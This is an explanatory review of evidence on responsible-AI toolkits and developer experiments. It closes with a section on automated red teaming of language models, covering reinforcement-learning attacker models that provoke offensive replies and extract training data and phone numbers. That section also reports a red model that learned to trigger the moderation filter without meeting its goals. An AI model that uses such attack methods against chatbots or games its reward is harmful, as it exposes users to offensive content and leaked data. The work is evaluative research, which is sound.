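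An equivalent for responsible AI would first need better studies to assess. Berman and colleagues want toolkit makers to test each step of a tool's theory of change, and suggest studying whole teams at several companies, with comparison groups where possible. Researchers would describe the participants and workplaces in enough detail for other companies to judge whether the results apply to them, and people affected by AI systems would help define success.

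Such studies need many more participants than a usability test. Suppose, for illustration, that a toolkit raises the share of teams that fix a serious problem from 30% to 50%, a large benefit. With ten teams in each group, an average of five would fix the problem with the toolkit and three without it. But even if the toolkit had no effect, the group using it would have at least two more teams that fixed the problem nearly a quarter of the time, by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real benefit at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need roughly 90 teams in each group.

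Few toolkit makers could afford this, so Berman and colleagues call for shared pools of participants and outside funding, and point to the World Bank's programmes for evaluating development projects. Outside funding would also reduce reliance on companies that profit from the systems being studied.

The researchers discuss weaknesses in the comparison with medicine and education. A drug stays the same during a trial, but software and the way a team works may change every month. Responsible AI also lacks agreed measures of success, and a bad measure can do harm. Critics of education research complain that test scores may reflect skill at taking tests more than learning, and a count of completed fairness assessments could mislead in the same way. Medicine and education have also struggled to reproduce their results.

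When a controlled study is impractical, Berman and colleagues suggest looking for the conditions under which tools seem to work, such as a supportive manager or a company culture that takes ethics seriously. This would help a company decide whether it is ready for a toolkit, but would not show how much the toolkit itself contributes.

They also concede that demanding strong evidence too early could stifle new ideas, and that an early sketch of a tool does not need the same tests as a finished one. The argument for stricter tests is strongest for tools that companies or governments already rely on.

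Four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness, but this is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because the researchers chose the tools for variety and looked only at published work in English. Companies may have run better tests and kept the results to themselves, but then buyers and regulators cannot use them.

### Validation across 226 tools

A larger review from Carnegie Mellon University, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The researchers started with 1,313 papers from a systematic search, added tools from five earlier reviews, and ended with 226 tools that offered concrete guidance. For each tool, they recorded which people and which stages of an AI project it addressed, and whether its makers reported any check of its usability or effectiveness.

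Only 36.3% of the tools came with any such check, even counting tests of the code and hypothetical case studies, in which the makers describe how someone might use the tool. Model Cards, for instance, validated its template with two hypothetical cases. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research finding that the template's emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms, including some that matter more to the communities affected. The share of tools whose makers had shown a benefit in real use must therefore be well below 36.3%.

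On the other hand, the count leaves out tests that the makers did not report, and independent researchers sometimes test a tool years after its release. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that busy companies are unlikely to search for such studies if the toolkit does not mention them. This is a plausible guess, but the review did not test it.

The validated tools were unevenly spread across the people and stages of a project:

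| Group or stage | Share of validated tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% |
| End-users | 11.0% |
| Affected communities | 9.8% |
| Deciding whether the system is worth building | 17.1% |
| Building the statistical model | 59.8% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring after release | 26.8% |

This leaves gaps at some of the most important decisions. Leaders decide whether to build a system and when to release it, but few validated tools are designed for them. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected communities a part in deciding whether a system is worth building. Many of the others help people only after release, when the harm may already have happened. One example is a method for finding out whether a company trained a model on a person's writing.

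Focusing on model-building can also hide problems that arise later. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on child abuse hotlines which found that different staff made different decisions from the same algorithm's output. Families could therefore be treated unequally even if a developer made the scores fair by every measure in a fairness library.

These results resemble what Wong and colleagues found in 2021. However, the larger review mixes old tools with new ones, and both reviews cover AI Fairness 360 and Model Cards, so the similarity does not show that newer toolkits have failed to improve. A fair test of progress would compare toolkits by release date.

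### More toolkits, and new ones for AI agents

The number of toolkits has grown considerably. The OECD's online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has held more than 1,000 entries. It had 939 in July 2025, after some were withdrawn following a regular review. The catalogue does not assess whether the tools work.

RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a report from a publicly funded research programme, finds little evidence that any of the catalogue's tools are widely used. It warns that toolkits can give companies a false sense of security through "checkbox compliance". The report is based on an online workshop in April 2025 with participants from universities, industry and government, so it reflects their experience and not a survey of companies.

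The workshop participants gave several reasons why toolkits are little used. Companies hesitate to invest in a toolkit that new laws may soon make obsolete, and small firms lack the time and staff. Developers often build toolkits without much input from the people who would use them. Evaluations may also begin so late in a project that fixing the problems they find is expensive. One team that wrote a guide to transparency rules for small businesses could not afford to keep updating it as the rules changed.

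Deng and colleagues' review of practitioner research is more encouraging. It cites several studies published since 2023 that found practitioners adopting toolkits in their daily work and adapting them. Both accounts could be right if companies use a few well-known toolkits and ignore hundreds of others. Sadek and colleagues found a similar pattern when they chose toolkits for their workshops, with only six of the 21 candidates for technical practitioners showing signs of recent use.

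RAi UK also describes a trial inside a company, which is still unusual. Delivery managers at Kainos, a technology firm, used a set of cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation in their own projects, and researchers surveyed them every week for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards and reported that they encouraged reflection and helped teams plan what to do. The cards also prompted people to ask whether AI was the right solution, a question that few toolkits raise. The difficulties included the extra time, uncertainty about how clients would react, and identifying everyone affected. Kainos concluded that the approach might not speed up a project but could improve the result. This is better evidence than a workshop with students because the managers had real projects and clients. However, it still relies on their own reports, and the account includes no comparison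 with similar projects that didn't use the cards.

Some of the newest toolkits are for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking flights or changing software. A checklist completed before release cannot anticipate everything an agent will do. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents open-source software that applies security controls while an agent is running. Unlike a worksheet, an automatic control can take effect without anyone first persuading a manager, although somebody still has to choose the rules and keep them switched on.

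Another toolkit for agents, listed by the OECD, connects risk assessment, red teaming and human approval in a single release process, so that dated evidence supports each decision to deploy. Tying the ethical work to the release decision addresses a weakness that Wong and colleagues identified. Whether approvers ever refuse a release will depend on the company. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) points out that research on the risks of agents has come mostly from governance frameworks and expert analysis, and less from the experience of developers who build agents.

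People outside companies have also gained some new tools. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announces one that the public, organisations and policymakers can use to identify potential harms.

New toolkits have changed more than the ways they are tested. In the first phase of *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 30 design professionals watched two videos of a toolkit and gave their opinions of it. The ratings were uniformly high, but they were based on the videos and came from experienced designers who already worked on AI products.

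*PrivacyAkinator* (2026) reports a stronger test. The tool uses a language model to ask developers multiple-choice questions about how their product handles personal data. Each participant completed one task with the tool and another with a worksheet from the US standards agency, and the researchers compared the answers with a reference list of privacy-related design decisions. Participants covered 47% more decisions with PrivacyAkinator. This is evidence that the tool helps developers make a fuller record, but the software generated its own worksheets, so some of the gain may reflect what it wrote rather than what the developers noticed. The task ended with the worksheet, so the study did not test whether developers with a fuller record go on to build products that protect privacy better.

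## Controlled experiments with developers

A more complete worksheet doesn't help a rejected job applicant if the hiring model stays the same. Researchers can check whether an intervention changes the model by randomly assigning developers to work with or without it, then testing what they build. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, did this with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Other experiments measure only whether developers notice a problem or what managers say they would do.

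### An experiment that tested the finished models

All the engineers had to write an algorithm that predicts how well people do in mathematics from the biographical details on a job application. They trained it on part of the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which includes a standardised test. They then predicted the scores of 20,000 people who were not in the training data, making 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers already knew these people's scores, so they could measure each algorithm's errors directly.

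The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The control group received biased training data, in which the people included were not a fair sample of the population.
- The second group received better data, without this flaw.
- The third group received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group received the biased data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

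*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample includes many women who did badly on the test and few who did well, a model trained on it will tend to predict low scores for women. One way to correct this is to give more weight to people the sample under-represents. For example, if high scorers make up 10% of the women in the sample but 30% of women in the population, each of them should count three times in training, and each of the other women about 0.8 times.

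Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university and did the task as graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at well-known companies. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years of experience.

The researchers randomly varied the rewards within each group. Under the registered plan, students had to reach one of two accuracy thresholds to pass, and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. The freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

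The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with the real scores and by running an audit in which the algorithms scored pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm predicts 250 points for a man and 240 for a woman with the same details, gender must account for the gap. The audit alone would miss indirect discrimination. For example, an algorithm that marks down everyone who has taken a career break would treat both candidates in each pair alike, even if most people with career breaks were women. The comparison with real scores can reveal such an error.

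Biased training data was the main cause of biased predictions, and better data reduced the bias. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with better data worked longer on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the rewards, probably because extra work improved the result more when the data were good.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. They found that engineers of the same gender, especially men, tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men.

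These results suggest that much of the responsibility lies with whoever pays for the data. An engineer can follow a checklist without anyone's permission, but usually needs a manager's approval to buy or collect a better sample. Yet most toolkits are written for developers, and few for the leaders who control budgets.

### Why a more accurate model may be no fairer

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not bias. Both words have a technical meaning here. Bias is the average error, or how far the predictions are above or below the true scores on average. Variance measures how widely the individual errors scatter around that average. A common measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, combines the two:

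mean squared error = bias² + variance

If a model scores one woman 18 points too low and another 2 points too low, its average error is −10. Each error is 8 points from that average, so the spread (the standard deviation) is 8. The mean of the squared errors is (324 + 4) / 2 = 164, which equals 10² + 8².

Now suppose a more careful engineer builds a model that scores the two women 14 and 6 points too low. It still scores women 10 points too low on average, but the spread of its errors falls from 8 to 4, which cuts the mean squared error by 29%, to 10² + 4² = 116. Removing the bias and leaving the spread at 8 would have cut the error much further, to 64.

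The formula works for any set of errors. Each error is the average error *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Because the deviations average zero, the middle term disappears when we take the mean, leaving *b*² plus the mean of *d*², which is the variance.

A steadier model may help or hurt the women it underrates, depending on how close their deserved scores are to the cut-off. If both women deserve 105 points and the employer requires 100, the first model gives them 87 and 103, so one passes. The steadier model gives them 91 and 99, and both fail. If they deserve 115, the first model again passes only one, while the steadier model passes both. A company that tracks only overall accuracy would see the same improvement in either case, and might wrongly conclude that its reminder had made the model fairer.

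### Technical guidance that most engineers did not follow

Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias. But most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. An engineer who tries to correct a distortion but gives extra weight to the wrong people adds a second distortion and has less time left for the rest of the model.

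The better results among engineers who understood the guidance may not be due to the guidance, because the researchers randomized only who received it. Better engineers may have been more likely both to understand the paper and to build a less biased model without it. A company deciding whether to send such a paper to all its engineers should therefore look at the average result for everyone who receives it, including those who ignore it.

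The guidance was short and free of jargon, which is what toolkit designers aim for. Most engineers still did not use it, even though a grade or a prize depended on the result.

### Noticing a problem without being told

Engineers in this experiment got a reminder of what to worry about, but in ordinary work they may have to notice the problem themselves. Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) tested whether engineers notice problems more often when they have a datasheet, a form that documents a data set.

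Boyd gave 23 engineers a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted its shop cameras to recognise repeat thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. Boyd also gave them 171 photographs of faces, selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. A system trained on them would probably make more mistakes with women and people who are not white. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented to publication.

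The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned how to do the job. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the questions began, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet at that moment, which supports the idea that it prompted them. But the numbers are small. Even if the 11 engineers who raised an issue would have done so with or without a datasheet, random assignment would have put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. News coverage of race and policing may also have affected both groups, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd.

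By the end of the questions, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one issue. Half of those 22 evidently knew enough to recognize a problem but had not mentioned it while working. A colleague who asks about ethical issues at the right moment might therefore achieve much of what the datasheet did, though Boyd did not test this.

Engineers who thought about the risks also reached opposite conclusions. One feared that a false match could bring police into the shop and endanger a customer's life. Another, who had the datasheet, was willing to accept more false matches because missing a thief would cost the shop more. A third read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task.

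### Listing more harms

Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. As they work, it shows them news reports of related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application and how it could harm people. *Farsight* (2024) evaluated the tool with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers.

The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each of three tools: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a document that combined existing guidance from Microsoft and academic researchers. Each participant first spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned tool to examine a system for detecting toxic text, and finally spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

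This last step makes the test more informative than the PrivacyAkinator study, in which software wrote part of the answer. Participants who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and those who used Farsight Lite listed three more. Participants who used the document showed almost no change. The recordings also suggest that most people began by thinking about technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but that after using any of the three tools, more of them started by asking who would use the system and for what.

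Seven people with experience of responsible AI rated how likely and how severe each listed harm was, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly in any group. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another: their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in the quality of the lists.

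A company team that receives a list of 12 harms has to decide which to fix first. If experienced people cannot agree on which are likely or severe, a manager under pressure can easily justify ignoring any of them. Some participants thought of remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when the system removed their posts, and one said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building. The study did not check whether anyone acted on these ideas.

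### Reaching people who are not interested

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who don't already care about responsible AI, whereas volunteers for a study of the subject probably do. At a partner company, they had watched a governance team patiently coach data scientists and get little response. The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about racist or sexist algorithms had led people in other fields to assume the problem did not concern them.

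As a remedy, they used a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of how the reader's own system could cause serious and unexpected harm. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Because hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, the system keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 participants filled in part of a Microsoft assessment form for their own projects. Everyone completed one section without stories, then another after seeing stories. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that the language model had produced from a simple prompt.

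| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Both groups had the same practice on the first section, so practice cannot explain the difference between them. The group that saw sticky stories had listed fewer categories at first and so had more left to find, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The extra time is harder to interpret because some of it was spent reading. Participants could ask for more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes on five of them.

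Five participants turned out to be advocates of responsible AI despite the screening, and the type of story made little difference to the harms they listed. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that a study of volunteers could underestimate the effect of a tool designed to persuade people who are indifferent. Such a study could also overestimate the effect of a tool that helps only people who are already motivated.

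Two months later, Nahar and colleagues also surveyed 25 of the participants about what they had done since, and nine replied. All six respondents from the sticky-story group described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three from the other group, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not yet acted on them. The survey offers more evidence of changed practice than the other studies of noticing do, but people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their accounts.

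Vivid stories could also lead a team to prepare for dramatic but improbable failures, leaving less time for common, less dramatic ones. The software was designed to pick the most severe stories, and the researchers admit that some were overly dramatic. In a separate test, 89% of the sticky stories were relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

### What managers do with a warning

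After a developer notices a bias, a manager may have to decide whether to use the system. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, studied how arguments about fairness affect this decision. They recruited about 500 Americans with management experience for an online experiment. About half said they made such decisions at work or might have to.

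Each participant considered two cases. In one, a technology company could adopt an algorithm for screening job applicants, and 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank could adopt a lending algorithm that charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest. Before the second case, a third of the participants read an article arguing that AI can never be free of bias, a third read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and a third read no article.

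The pessimistic article lowered participants' willingness to recommend the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical manager from the 50th percentile to the 39th. The article comparing algorithms with people raised it by 0.19 standard deviations. When participants had to answer yes or no, the pessimistic article's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Telling participants about the existing process had a larger effect than either article. In both cases, the gap between groups was wider under the human process than under the algorithm that would replace it. The researchers told some participants this, let others click to find out, and did not mention it to the rest. Those who were told were 0.65 standard deviations more willing to recommend the algorithm. The pessimistic article may also have made people less inclined to click.

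A warning about bias can therefore make hiring less fair, because a manager who reads that the algorithm favours men may reject it and go back to recruiters who favour men even more. The pessimistic article also led participants to expect more lawsuits if the company adopted the algorithm. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so abandoning the algorithm may protect the company from lawsuits without making its hiring fairer. A fairness report would be more useful to a manager if it gave the same measure for both the model and the current hiring process.

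How a warning was presented also mattered. In a second experiment, also with about 500 people, some participants read a sociologist's expert report on the algorithm in plain prose, while others read a physicist's version with the same text and its points repeated in mathematical notation. When the report was critical, the mathematical version reduced yes-or-no recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations, although it contained no new argument. Managers may likewise give the numerical output of a fairness library more weight than it deserves.

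### From the experiment to the company

The experiments cover different stages between receiving an intervention and changing a product:

| Experiment | Participants | Setting | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues (engineers) | About 400, mostly bootcamp students | Graded homework or a paid contest | Building: the errors and bias of finished models |
| Boyd | 23 engineers, eight of them students | About 25 minutes of planning | Noticing |
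| *Farsight* | 42 Google employees | One session of 60 or 90 minutes | Noticing |
| Nahar and colleagues | 29 practitioners | About an hour on their own projects | Noticing, and a few reports of later changes |
| Cowgill and colleagues (managers) | About 1,000 people in two experiments | Online survey with fictional cases | Intending |

None of these studies tested a released product or measured what happened to the people it affected. Only the experiment with engineers examined finished models, and those were built for the experiment.

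Using students does not invalidate a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but the effect may differ among experienced staff. The technical guidance might have worked better with engineers who already knew how to correct a skewed sample. But students have an unusually strong reason to take a reminder seriously if it comes with graded homework, while a company's engineers might delete it unread.

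The grading also rewarded engineers for reducing bias in a way that companies often do not. The engineers trained their models on a skewed sample, but the researchers judged the predictions against the real scores of a representative one. Many companies can judge a model only against their own past records, which may contain the same bias as the training data.

Suppose a company's records understate women's ability by 10 points, and two models' errors each have a standard deviation of 8 points. One model reproduces the understatement and the other corrects it. Measured against women's true ability, the biased model has a mean squared error of 164 and the fair one 64. Measured against the company's records, the figures reverse, because the fair model appears to overrate women by an average of 10 points. An engineer whose bonus depends on accuracy against the records would lose money by fixing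 the bias.

Short sessions probably make most tools look better than they would in daily use. Ten of the 11 engineers who received Boyd's datasheet read at least part of it, but they had only a few documents to look at and a researcher was watching. Farsight's benefit lasted into the next ten-minute task, which is weak evidence that it would last a month. Sticky stories depend on surprise, so the twentieth may have less effect than the first. Short sessions could instead make technical guidance look worse, since a method that confuses people in a homework assignment may become routine after a few projects.

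The experiments leave out managers and product deadlines, which can stop engineers from fixing a problem they have found. The engineers in the prediction experiment could change their algorithms without persuading anyone or delaying a launch. But they could not ask for better data, as a company can, and better data was the most effective remedy in the study.

A trial inside a company could use the same audit. Managers would give a reminder or technical guidance to a random half of their teams. Researchers would then send each team's model pairs of applications that differ only in gender, before release and again some months after release, to test whether the teams had changed the product and whether the change lasted. Because the audit measures the size of the gender gap, the trial would probably need fewer teams than one that only counted how many had fixed a problem.

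## What red teaming finds in models

Red-team research mostly measures how models behave, whereas the experiments with developers measured what people do with a tool. Researchers send a model test inputs and count the failures. Software can do this hundreds of thousands of times, but the number of failures they find depends heavily on how the inputs are written and which people or software judge the replies.

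### A language model that writes the tests

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to find a chatbot's failures without paying people to write every test. Their target model was a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The method has three steps:

1. A "red" language model, in this case Gopher again, writes a question.
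2. The chatbot replies.
3. A classifier, made from a much smaller version of Gopher, estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

The researchers had trained the classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data set, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. They then compared four ways of writing questions:

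- In zero-shot generation, the red model simply continues a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". The researchers collected half a million different questions this way.
- In stochastic few-shot generation, the list already contains five of those questions as examples, chosen mostly from the ones that drew offensive replies. The chance of choosing a question is proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's score for the reply. A question with a score of 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0.1.
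- In supervised learning, the researchers train the red model further on the zero-shot questions that worked, so that it writes more like them.
- In reinforcement learning, the red model writes questions, receives a reward for each reply, and changes in whatever way earns more reward. The reward is −ln(1 − r), which keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain: a score of 0.9 earns 2.3, and a score of 0.99 earns 4.6.

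Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one successful question and repeat it. To discourage this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the red model's starting point, which was the model from the supervised method:

training loss = α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

Training reduces this loss. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next words, where p is a word's new probability and q is its original one. Suppose, to simplify, that the red model originally used a certain word 1% of the time. Raising that to 5% gives a penalty of about 0.04, while raising it to 78% gives about 3.1, roughly 75 times as much. A large α keeps the questions close to the original variety, and a small α gives more weight to provoking offensive replies.

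### Difficulty and variety

The half-million zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The other methods drew more offensive replies, but their questions were more alike. Self-BLEU, in the table below, measures how much the wording of each question overlaps with that of the others, so a higher score means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
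|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of offensive replies, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". The red model was repeatedly generating questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A thousand such questions would produce about 420 offensive replies, compared with 37 from a thousand zero-shot questions. Many of the 420 would be examples of the same problem, though, and the 37 would probably reveal more kinds of problem. A company needs varied questions to find different kinds of problem,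 and difficult ones to see what a determined attacker could do.

The same chatbot had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour) of 3.7% or 42.3%, depending on the questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users would meet an offensive reply. Because the rate depends on the questions, a company that announces a lower rate for its new model also needs to show that the tests were as hard as before.

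At α = 0.4, the red model drew offensive replies slightly more often than the questions written by people, with similar variety. The comparison favours the red model, however, because it trained against this chatbot, while the people had written their questions to provoke other chatbots. The red model and people also seem to find different failures. People relied more on questions that were themselves offensive, while the red model often provoked offensive replies with innocent ones. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies to the red model, 37 never appeared in the human data set.

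The red model, which writes the test questions, does not need to be large. A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters wrote more varied zero-shot questions than the large model did, and 4.3% of them drew offensive replies. Using a smaller model makes automated red teaming cheaper for both companies and attackers.

### Leaked data, phone numbers and long conversations

Perez and colleagues used the same method to look for other harms by changing the red model's instructions or the test for failure. To find leaked training data, they searched the chatbot's replies for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in its training data. They found 1,709 replies with such a passage. In 821 of them, the passage occurred only once in the training data, so even rare text could leak.

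The red model also wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained one. Some numbers belonged to real helplines or private individuals, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. In a similar test for email addresses, the replies included 749 addresses that appeared in the training data.

Perez and colleagues tested for bias between groups by having the red model write both the names of groups and the questions about them. The chatbot's replies were offensive about white men more often than about Jains, for example. The researchers suspected that the chatbot's written instructions had led it to favour minority groups. Letting a model name the groups can reveal a bias nobody thought to test for, but the list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so someone still had to sort through it.

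Finally, the red model and the chatbot held conversations of up to 16 turns, which revealed patterns that single-question tests would miss. When the red model tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

These results are evidence that red teaming finds a chatbot's failures. The paper suggests many repairs, such as deleting an offensive joke that occurs 546 times in the training data, blocking certain phrases, or training the chatbot on its failures. But the researchers did not retest the chatbot with any of these repairs, so the study does not show that the findings led to a safer product.

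### What a clean test result proves

Perez and colleagues point out that if no test produces a failure, this is evidence of low risk only for inputs like those tested. Statistics can put a number on that risk. Suppose each conversation has the same small chance p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

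(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail in any of 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion similar conversations. That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The company would need ten million tests without a failure to lower the limit to 300.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 questions are 100 questions with trivial changes of wording, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, then n is effectively 100 and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. The bound also doesn't apply if users do things that the tests left out, such as uploading documents or talking for hours.

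Testers can learn more by asking each question many times. A chatbot may refuse a request 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once. A single test would almost certainly miss this, but if users make the same request 10,000 times, the chatbot will comply about ten times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that the chatbot complies the question's elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

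Their method converts each question's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Near the top of the range, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of questions.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a company to release a model it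 should have held back.

Like the 3/n bound, the forecasts depend on future questions resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their questions in response to the model. The researchers also had no practical way to check the forecasts against billions of real conversations.

### More varied attacks

Later researchers have tried to get difficult questions without losing variety. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, gave the red model an extra reward for each question that differed from those it had already written. They measured differences in wording and meaning, and added a small bonus for randomness. The randomness bonus alone was not enough, because a red model can choose at random among the same few questions.

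This method produced about 50,000 different questions that drew replies scoring above 0.9 for toxicity from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, which differed only in their random starting point, produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such questions. A company that ran the ordinary method once could therefore greatly underestimate the number of failures.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split automated red teaming into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. First, a language model lists many different attacker goals, each with a test of whether a reply meets it. A red-teaming model then makes several attempts at each goal, and gets a higher reward if an attempt both succeeds and differs in style from its earlier ones. Part of the reward is for staying close to an example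 of the goal.

They compared methods by attacking GPT-4 Turbo. A diversity score of 0 means that the attacks were all alike.

| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and one example, without training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 |
| Several attempts, with a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 |

The last method is a clear improvement, but its success rate counts any reply that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, success fell to about 3%. The red model had mostly learned to set off the filter, whether or not it achieved the assigned goal. If a company had assigned 100 goals to cover 100 risks, the high success rate would falsely suggest that it had tested them all.

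Limited variety in attacks remains a problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not automatically make attacks more varied, and that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety of attacks during training as well as their success rate.

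### When the judge is wrong

All these results depend on an automated judge. On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, Perez and colleagues' classifier was right 84.5% of the time. Because offensive replies to ordinary questions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the results. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, more than half of the 3.7% of replies it flagged in the zero-shot test would be mistakes.

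The researchers caught one such error themselves. The classifier rated the red model's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the classifier's training data, the provocative person had always spoken first, so the classifier had learned to associate speaking first with being offensive. When the researchers added "Hello" before each question, so that the question was no longer the first thing said, the gap disappeared.

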